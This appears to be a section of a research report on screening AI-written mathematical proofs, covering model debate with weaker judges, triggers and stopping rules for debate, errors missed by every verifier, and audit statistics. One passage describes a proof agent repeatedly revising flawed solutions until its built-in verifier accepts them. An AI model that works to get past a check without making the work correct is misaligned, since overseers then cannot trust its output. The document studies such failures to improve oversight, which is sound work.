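Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, tested debate on tasks where the judge can inspect the answer. A strong model, the proposer, wrote a program for a competition problem or solved a visual logic puzzle from the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark. The same model, in a separate role as critic, agreed or disagreed with the answer and gave reasons. A weaker judge then decided whether the answer was correct. For comparison, the judge also worked without a critic, reading only the answer and the proposer's defence of it.

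The table shows how much macro-F1 changed when the researchers added the critic. F1 combines precision and recall, and macro-F1 averages the F1 scores for correct and incorrect answers. The last two columns show how often the judge did its own checking in a sample of its correct verdicts.

| Proposer and critic | Judge | Task | Change in macro-F1 | Judge checked, no critic | Judge checked, with critic |
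|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 points | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | +14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Logic | +15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | GPT-OSS-20B | Code | +1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

Debate helped when the critic could tell right answers from wrong ones better than the judge could alone, and the judge checked the criticism for itself. In the two pairs that didn't benefit, the critic was no better than the judge, and once the judge had a critic to rely on, it checked less and tended to summarise the disagreement without testing it. Every strong model, including those in these two pairs, was better at checking answers than at producing them, so that ability alone wasn't enough to make debate help.

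In the three successful pairs, the judge's false-acceptance rate fell by 7.3 to 10.0 points, while its false-rejection rate stayed about the same. Used as a screen, the debate would therefore send the expert fewer invalid claims while rejecting few additional valid ones. The size of the effect depends partly on how the instruction is worded, as the gain for the large Qwen pair fell from 14.0 to 7.3 points under a simpler instruction.

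Five pairs are too few to establish a rule, as Elasky and colleagues acknowledge. The two conditions also failed together, so we can't tell from the results which one matters more. The study compared debate to a single judge, not to a panel vote using the same amount of compute. On the code tasks, adding a second independent advocate for the proposer did not close the gap for the large Qwen pair, but we can't infer from this how a dozen separate verdicts would perform.

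The two studies seem to disagree about whether weaker AI judges benefit from debate, but their judges faced different tasks. Carro and colleagues' judges had to decide between two accounts of a topic such as the history of supersonic aircraft. They had no document to consult, so they had to rely on their own knowledge or trust the more convincing speaker. One speaker always had to defend a falsehood. Elasky and colleagues' judges had the problem and the answer in front of them and could test an objection by working through a counterexample. The critic in their study could also agree with the proposer. Even so, both studies found that some AI judges gained from debate and others didn't.

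Screening a proof is more like the code and logic tasks, since the judge can see the proof and an objection can point to a particular step. For example, the judge can check a counterexample to a lemma. But if the debaters disagree about a cited theorem that the judge can't look up, or about whether experts in the field would accept a gap, the judge must again decide whom to believe. Requiring a separate check of each objection should make the judge less dependent on the debaters' word, which may be why Nie and colleagues' error validator improved the results of a debate.

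### Choosing which claims to debate

Several conditions could trigger a debate, and they differ in whether they can reach a unanimous error.

| Trigger | What it needs before any debate | Can it reach a unanimous error? |
|---|---|---|
| Split vote | Nothing beyond the votes | No |
| Low confidence | A confidence score from each verifier | Yes, if a verifier is unsure |
| Learned predictor | Labelled claims for training | Yes, if the predictor flags the claim |
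| High stakes | A rule for which claims matter most | Yes, among those claims |
| Random audit | A random sample of unanimous verdicts | Yes, within the sample |

A split vote is the trigger for debate that requires the least computation. The panels in *When Debate Helps* began in full agreement on about 66% of questions, so debating only after a split vote would have avoided about two thirds of the debates. The paper does not report how accurate this rule would have been, because its panels debated every question.

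When valid claims are rare, the direction of a split vote also affects how much a debate helps. With the five independent verifiers from the earlier voting example and a base rate of 5%, a claim accepted by three votes to two has a 7% chance of being valid, compared with 0.2% for one rejected by three to two. If debate reverses half of the wrong verdicts and 7.5% of the right ones, debating 1,000 narrowly accepted claims removes 465 invalid ones and loses about five of the 70 valid ones. Debating 1,000 narrowly rejected claims recovers one valid claim and lets through about 75 invalid ones. A screen with a limited budget should therefore send narrow acceptances to debate first.

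Reported confidence is a better guide to accuracy for people than for some models. After reading a debate, Carro and colleagues' human judges were right 61.3% of the time overall. Judgments made with a confidence of at least 85 out of 100 were right 75.0% of the time, but they made up only 27.6% of the total. The rest were right about 56% of the time. A rule that escalated every judgment below 85 would escalate nearly three quarters of the cases. The model Gemma-3-4B reported an average confidence above 93 in every condition, even when most of its answers were wrong, so its confidence would be useless for deciding when to escalate.

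A screen could also use a trained classifier to decide when to start a debate. In iMAD, a 2025 system, one model answers a question and criticises its own answer. A small classifier then checks the text for signs of hesitation and starts a debate only if it predicts that the debate will correct a mistake. In principle, this could catch an error that every verifier accepts but expresses doubts about. But iMAD was designed for question answering, and a version for proofs would need to be trained on labelled proofs, which are scarce.

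For high-stakes claims, a screen might include a debate even when the panel agrees. Sedoc and colleagues' stricter questioning caught two thirds of the wrong answers on which eight runs had agreed, but it also rejected about a fifth of the right ones. Sending claims that fail such questioning to an expert would therefore be safer than discarding them.

Random audits are mainly useful for measuring errors. In the example with 1,000 claims, the panel is unanimous on 740 and wrong on 40 of these, or 5.4%. A random audit of 50 unanimous claims would include between two and three errors on average, so it would correct very few but give a rough estimate of the total. Unanimous rejections need the audit most, because experts will eventually read the claims that the panel accepts, but nobody reads the ones it rejects. The audit should use an expert or a different kind of check, because a debate among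 the same verifiers would start with no one objecting.

### When to stop a debate

Most of the benefit of a debate comes early. The next table shows results for Qwen3-4B panels over five rounds, averaged across four ways of forming the panel and five benchmarks.

| Rounds of debate | Majority right | Panel unanimous | At least one member right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 76.1% | 66.5% | 84.0% |
| 1 | 78.1% | 72.1% | 85.3% |
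| 2 | 78.3% | 86.1% | 82.2% |
| 3 | 78.4% | 91.7% | 80.6% |
| 5 | 78.2% | 95.8% | 79.3% |

The first round of debate produced almost all of the gain. Later rounds mostly brought the members into agreement, and some of them gave up correct answers. After five rounds, the panels agreed on nearly every question but were right on only 78%, so agreement after a long debate is weak evidence that the answer is correct. A screen should keep the original votes, since they show where the verifiers disagreed before they influenced one another.

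The judge model that breaks tied votes explains only part of these gains. Using it before any debate raised accuracy by only 0.4 points, while using it after two or three rounds raised accuracy by about two points more.

A simple adaptive rule is to stop the debate as soon as the panel agrees. If a unanimous panel always stays unanimous, the unanimity rates in these experiments imply an average of about 0.9 rounds per question instead of five. With four agents, the rule would use fewer than eight calls per question, including the first answers, compared with 24 for the full debate. Anyone using the rule for screening would still have to measure its accuracy, because it also ends a debate when a correct dissenter gives in too soon.

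A single criticism may be enough. Elasky and colleagues removed all the rebuttals and showed the judge only the proposed answer and the opening statements. In the three pairs that benefited from debate, the judge gave the same verdict as after a full debate in 94% to 99% of cases. The full debate was not measurably more accurate, so it takes less computation to have one critic check the answer and then give the answer and the criticism to a judge. Carro and colleagues cite earlier work in which accuracy stopped improving after about four rounds, and another study in which it fell with more rounds.

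Longer debates may still help with proofs, where an objection sometimes takes several exchanges to become precise. AEGIS-D used up to five rounds to achieve its large gain in precision over a single judge, but no published test shows how much the later rounds contributed. Until someone measures this on proofs, one round of criticism is a reasonable default, with more rounds only while the verifiers are still raising new objections or answering old ones. If they start repeating themselves and still disagree, the claim should go to an expert with the disputed step marked.

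## Errors that every verifier missed

Voting, debate and error search can catch a mistake only if at least one verifier notices it. If none does, researchers learn of it only later, when an expert, another system or the authors find it. The known cases therefore show what kinds of errors get through but are a poor guide to how many.

### Repeating the mistake or filling the gap

Naik and colleagues report that repeating a bad inference and silently filling a gap are common in all the models they tested. They give one example of each, both from GPT-OSS-120B judging an Olympiad proof under a short general instruction.

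In the first example, the proof combined inequalities in an invalid way. A simple mistake of this type is to subtract one inequality from another. Both 5 ≥ 4 and 3 ≥ 1 are true, but 5 − 3 is less than 4 − 1. The model repeated the proof's invalid step in its own analysis and approved it. The error was exposed by a different instruction, Logic Chain Verifier, which makes the model identify each step's claim and premises, then decide whether the claim follows from them.

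In the second example, the proof's case analysis was incomplete. The model supplied the missing argument, which was central to the proof, and passed the proof without mentioning the gap. An instruction called Proof Repair caught this error. It tells the model to act as an editor and identify what would need to change if each step were wrong. The model must answer "incorrect" if it can name specific changes that the proof needs, such as an added case, a reversed inequality or an extra hypothesis, and may answer "correct" only if every step is valid as written.

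Proof Repair treats the need to fill a gap as a reason to reject a proof. It would reject the earlier proof about f(x)² = x² because that proof needs an added argument to rule out mixed signs.

The instruction probably helps less with the first habit, because a model that accepts a bad inference will find nothing to repair. It may also be too strict. Naik and colleagues describe it as rejecting proofs that need non-trivial fixes, but as printed, it rejects a proof that needs any concrete change, which could include correcting a misprint. Their final panel, which they chose for balanced accuracy, does not include it. One instruction in that panel tells the model to accept small gaps that are trivial to fill, so the model still has to judge which gaps are trivial.

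A verifier can also correctly reject a proof without finding its annotated error. Naik and colleagues gave their twelve error-finding instructions to GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3.5-35B. About 15% of the errors these models detected did not match the annotated one. Some of these may have been second errors in the same proof, but in other cases the model probably rejected a flawed proof for the wrong reason.

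### The manuscripts that OpenAI withdrew and revised

The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that the manuscripts came from an evaluation in which OpenAI gave the model roughly 4,000 problems. OpenAI grouped the manuscripts into 372 families of related results. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that the company published the ones it judged significant enough. OpenAI consulted an independent advisory group of mathematicians about the release, but the group has not endorsed the findings.

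OpenAI used Lean to check many of the proofs and warned that some results without a formal proof could contain errors. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* cites Retraction Watch, a site that tracks withdrawn papers, as reporting that a company representative said about half of the results had appeared without full verification. In late November, Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) cited the repository as showing that about 42% of the main results had a Lean proof. DeMillo and Lipton counted 162 checked manuscripts, which is 22% of the 722 papers but about 44% of the 372 families, so their count and Infobae's 42% may describe the same set of proofs.

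On 7 October, one day after the release, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a single sign error. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that the error invalidated a central argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two depended on. Each withdrawn file now has a note explaining the gap. OpenAI also revised 14 other manuscripts to repair proofs, correct claims, clarify hypotheses and dependencies, and update an old citation. The company records corrections as new versions and keeps the earlier ones public.

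Reports differ on who found the sign error. According to Fakti.bg, OpenAI said that an internal audit found it. According to Infobae's November article, which cites Scientific American, outside experts did. If an internal audit could find the error within a day of publication, OpenAI could presumably have run it before the release.

The same article still lists three withdrawals. It also cites a report in The Conversation that OpenAI had corrected other manuscripts whose errors invalidated their conclusions. It is unclear whether those manuscripts are among the 14.

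The 17 manuscripts that OpenAI withdrew or revised in the first few days make up 2.4% of the collection. The true share with errors is probably higher, because many of the others had neither a formal proof nor an expert reader. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, looked at thirty manuscripts in his field and found seven of them relevant and only one formally verified. Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the collection to be correct or fixable, but some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones.

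### Mistakes that survived earlier reviews

Nie and colleagues ran OSVerify, their system for proposing possible errors and checking each one, on 11 OpenAI preprints that each claimed to solve a central problem in some area of mathematics. They used frontier models instead of the weaker ones from their benchmark tests. In all 11 preprints, OSVerify found nontrivial mistakes that OpenAI's internal models had overlooked. Human experts confirmed the mistakes.

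The main conclusions of all 11 preprints remained valid after revision, so whether OpenAI's models falsely accepted them depends on the marking rule. If a mistake in a lemma counts as substantial only when nobody can repair it, the models may have been right to pass these preprints. But a mathematician who relied on one of the faulty statements could still have been misled. We also can't estimate how common such mistakes are from this sample, because the researchers chose preprints with unusually ambitious claims.

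OSVerify also found a mistake in an earlier version of a paper on the Manin constant conjecture, a number theory problem that had been open for more than fifty years. Human readers had missed the mistake, and so had 12 rounds of AI review with Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra Pro. If the rounds were independent and each had a 50% chance of finding the mistake, all 12 would miss it only about once in 4,000 times. With a 5% chance per round, all 12 would miss it 54% of the time. The mistake may therefore have been very hard to spot, or the two models may have tended to miss the same kinds of mistakes, but a single case isn't enough to tell which.

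The system that succeeded here worked differently from the earlier reviews, which fits the evidence that a new kind of check helps more than repeating the same one. However, Shurui Liu is an author of both the OSVerify paper and the Manin constant paper, so the finding did not come from an independent test. Nie and colleagues also don't report how many mistaken objections OSVerify raised in these case studies. That number matters because a system that objects often enough will find real mistakes, but someone has to read all its objections.

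OSVerify has also passed new proofs that human experts later confirmed. Nie and colleagues paired it with an automated problem solver to work on relative Langlands duality, a programme that connects several parts of number theory and geometry. The two systems produced proofs of three open statements without a formal proof checker, and OSVerify passed the final versions.

Human-written mathematics contains similar errors. OSVerify found mistakes in papers under review at leading journals or already published in them, and the authors revised their work. Nie and colleagues report only the mistakes found, and Barkallah and colleagues' collection includes only papers with known errors, so we can't use either source to estimate the error rate of human papers or to tell whether AI-written proofs contain more errors.

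### Valid proofs of the wrong question

The clearest figures on what passes a model's check come from Aletheia, a mathematics research agent from Google DeepMind. In *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026) gave Aletheia 700 problems listed as open in an online database of Paul Erdős's problems. Aletheia's own verifier, which reads proofs written in ordinary language, passed 212 candidate solutions, and human experts then graded 200 of them.

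| Expert verdict | Solutions | Share of those graded |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed | 137 | 68.5% |
| Valid, but for a misread question | 50 | 25% |
| Valid for the intended question | 13 | 6.5% |

An expert had to read about 15 solutions for each one that answered the intended question. The figure would have been about three if solutions that misread the question had counted as successes. Since the problems were hard and correct solutions were rare, even a fairly good verifier could have passed a set with this few successes. The experts did not grade the solutions that the verifier rejected, so we don't know how many of those were valid.

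The 50 solutions that misread their problems were logically sound, but they answered versions Erdős had not intended. Feng and colleagues point out that formal verification would not have caught these errors, because a computer can check a proof of the misread version just as easily.

A valid solution to the right question may still not be new. The researchers credit the project with addressing 13 of the open problems. Of these, 5 had seemingly new solutions, and Aletheia found solutions to the other 8 in the existing literature. A week after the first version of the paper, the researchers reclassified one supposedly new solution as an independent rediscovery. They also warn of "subconscious plagiarism", in which a model reproduces an argument from its training data without crediting the source.

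### Aletheia on the First Proof problems

A newer Aletheia attempted the first ten First Proof problems in February 2026. Feng, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Aletheia tackles FirstProof autonomously*, ran two versions, A and B, built on different Gemini models, and each wrote solutions to the same six problems. Aletheia's built-in verifier had to accept a solution before Gemini 3 Deep Think checked it again as a journal referee would.

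The second check classified each solution as correct, wrong or fixable. "Correct" meant flawless, while a fixable solution went forward after the model revised it. The check rejected one solution to a seventh problem, and the other twelve went to human experts.

| Solution | Second model check | Expert verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Problem 5, version B | Correct | Misread a term |
| Problem 7, version A | Fixable, then revised | Critically flawed |
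| Problem 8, version A | Correct | Inadequate |
| Problem 8, version B | Correct | Correct according to 5 of 7 experts |
| The other eight | Correct (one after revision) | Correct |

At least three of the twelve solutions that passed both model checks were unacceptable. Google reported solving six of ten problems by counting the better of the two solutions to each, which its researchers chose using their own expertise. Screening without experts would not have shown which solution to keep.

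The first batch had no official grading, so these grades come from experts the Aletheia team consulted, some of whom were partly affiliated with Google. OpenAI also attempted all ten problems and wrote in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that correctness was hard to establish without expert review.

In the second batch, the agent in *ProofCouncil* (2026) submitted solutions to nine of the ten problems. The referees passed six, asked for major revisions to one and rejected two, so a third of the submissions failed. A quarter of Aletheia's solutions failed, or a third if the disputed one counts as a failure. Both samples are small, and the problems were different.

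Version A's solution to problem 7 relied on the claim that the Euler characteristic, the number V − E + F from Euler's formula, is even for any manifold (a curved space of any dimension) with a symmetry that swaps its points in pairs and leaves none fixed. On a cube's surface, swapping each point with the one opposite pairs up the 8 corners, 12 edges and 6 faces, so 8 − 12 + 6 must be even. A space made of infinitely many pieces has no such finite counts, and the solution never showed that its manifold met the finiteness conditions the argument needs.

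In the second check, the model was asked to look for unstated assumptions. It fixed a problem in this solution but left the fatal error in place.

*Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* used the same solution to test a verifier based on GPT-5.4. The verifier struggled to disprove the false claim, partly because counterexamples are scarce online. It also tended to object to an assumption that specialists accept for this problem. To test whether it could find the real error rather than reject the solution for the wrong reason, the researchers cut the solution to its first argument and stated the accepted assumption explicitly.

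Seven mathematicians, four of them specialists in the field, assessed version B's solution to problem 8. Five accepted it and two considered it incomplete, but none claimed that the argument contained an error. Most thought some steps were vague, and they disagreed about whether a paper with such gaps would need only minor revisions. More votes could show how widely experts disagree, but not who is right unless the experts first agreed on a standard.

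**Revising until the verifier accepts.** Problem 7 took about ten times as much computation as Aletheia had ever used on a problem before, partly because a solution needed more exchanges to get past the built-in verifier. Repeated attempts can weaken the check. Suppose a system can't solve a problem, and its verifier accepts each flawed attempt 10% of the time. If the attempts are independent, there is an 88% chance that at least one of 20 will pass. If the system also revises each attempt in response to the verifier's objections, it removes only the errors that the verifier detects. A solution that has been through many rounds therefore deserves a check from a verifier that took no part in them.

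### Which method could catch which error

These cases include five kinds of error. No study appears to have tested votes, debate, error search and formal proof on errors sorted this way, so the table gives inferences from the cases and the evidence in earlier sections.

| Error | Example | More votes | Debate | Error search | Formal proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local slip | OpenAI's sign error | If enough runs notice it | Yes, once someone objects | Yes, if proposed | Yes |
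| Unmet hypothesis | Aletheia, problem 7 | Rarely | If the judge can look up the theorem | If the model knows or finds the conditions | Yes |
| Missing case | Naik and colleagues' second example | Rarely, if models fill the gap | Yes, once someone objects | Yes, if proposed | Yes, but the prover may add the case |
| Misread problem | 50 Erdős solutions | No, if the models share the reading | If a debater knows the intended meaning | If the model knows the intended meaning | No |
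| False citation | A lemma in the second First Proof batch | No | If the judge can read the source | If the model can read the source | Only if the cited result is false |

**A local slip**, such as a wrong sign, is the easiest kind of error to confirm once someone looks at the right line, but finding that line is difficult. Extra votes help when the model flags the slip in some runs and the threshold is strict enough for those runs to get the proof rejected. If the model repeats the bad step nearly every time, changing the instruction is more promising. A formal proof of the theorem would show that the result is true despite the slip, but the written argument could still contain it.

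**An unmet hypothesis** is hard for a panel to catch when no member knows the theorem's exact conditions. Naik and colleagues' instruction to check every theorem's conditions gives a model specific things to check, but a model that remembers the theorem wrongly will check the wrong conditions. Looking up the theorem in a reliable source would work better. Lean won't accept a proof that applies a theorem without proving its conditions, but the theorem has to be in Lean's library, or someone has to formalize it first.

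**A missing case** is easy to overlook because a verifier may fill it in. Besides using Proof Repair, a screen could check the proof against a list of required cases drawn up in advance. Lean will not accept a proof with a missing case, but an automated prover may supply the case itself.

A proof of a **misread problem** can pass every check of its reasoning. Naik and colleagues' instruction to compare the proven result with the problem statement can catch a proof that covers only special cases. But if the published wording is ambiguous, this comparison can't show which reading Erdős meant, so someone has to consult the literature or a specialist. A very short solution to a problem that has been open for decades is a good reason to do so.

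A formal statement can misrepresent the intended problem too. *Turing Agent* (2026) describes a tool, BEq+, that tries to prove that a formal statement and a trusted reference version imply each other. If it succeeds in both directions, the two are equivalent. If it fails, they may still be equivalent, because the search may have been too short. The tool also needs a trusted reference, which most new research questions won't have.

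Detecting **a false citation** requires the cited work. Several models that recall the same nonexistent result could all accept a lemma like the false one in the second First Proof batch. A verifier with access to the literature could compare the lemma with the source, although many papers are behind paywalls. Formalizing the argument in Lean would require a proof of the lemma, which would expose a false one. But a formal proof would not show that a true lemma is attributed to the wrong source, or that the whole result is already known.

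### How an audit can limit what is missed

Nobody can list the errors that every verifier missed, but experts can limit how common they are by auditing a random sample of accepted claims. Suppose a share q of the accepted claims is invalid. The chance that a random sample of n contains no invalid claim is (1 − q)ⁿ. To find the largest share that is still reasonably compatible with a clean audit, set this chance to 5% and solve for q:

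q = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is about 3/n.

If experts audit 100 claims and find no errors, q is about 3%. We can then say with 95% confidence that at most about 3% of the accepted claims are invalid. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

| Claims audited | Upper limit if no errors are found | Upper limit if one error is found |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5.8% | 9.1% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 4.7% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1.6% |
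| 1,000 | 0.3% | 0.5% |

If an audit of 100 manuscripts from a collection of 722 found no flaws, the result would still be compatible with up to 19 flawed manuscripts in the collection. This limit is slightly below 3% because the audit covers a substantial part of the collection. The audit limits only the share of *accepted* claims that are invalid. Estimating the false-acceptance rate also requires an estimate of how many invalid claims entered screening.

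The calculation assumes that the sample is random. Buzzard's thirty manuscripts were all in his own field, so they are weak evidence about operator algebras or statistical physics. Readers also tend to choose the most famous results, which may have been checked more than the rest.

It also assumes that an error in one claim doesn't make an error in another more likely. OpenAI's sign error affected three related manuscripts, so an auditor who checked all three would have learned less than from checking three unrelated ones. An auditor could instead choose families of related manuscripts at random and check every manuscript in each. The limit would then apply to the share of families with at least one error.

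Experts miss errors too. If an auditor finds only 80% of the invalid claims in the sample, an audit of 100 claims that finds no errors gives an upper limit of about 3.7% instead of 3%. One way to estimate the auditor's miss rate is to add proofs with known errors to the sample without telling the auditor which they are.

The auditor also needs to know what counts as an error. A reader who checked only the reasoning would have approved 63 of Aletheia's 200 graded Erdős solutions, but only 13 of those 63 answered the intended question. An audit of research claims should therefore record separately whether the proof is valid, whether it answers the intended question and whether the result is new.

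The main obstacle is cost. At the rate of the second First Proof batch, auditing 100 manuscripts would need about 77 referees. An organisation that publishes hundreds of results at once could pay for such an audit before releasing them. It could also audit results that have a formal proof separately from those that don't, and spend most of the experts' time on proofs that no computer has checked.
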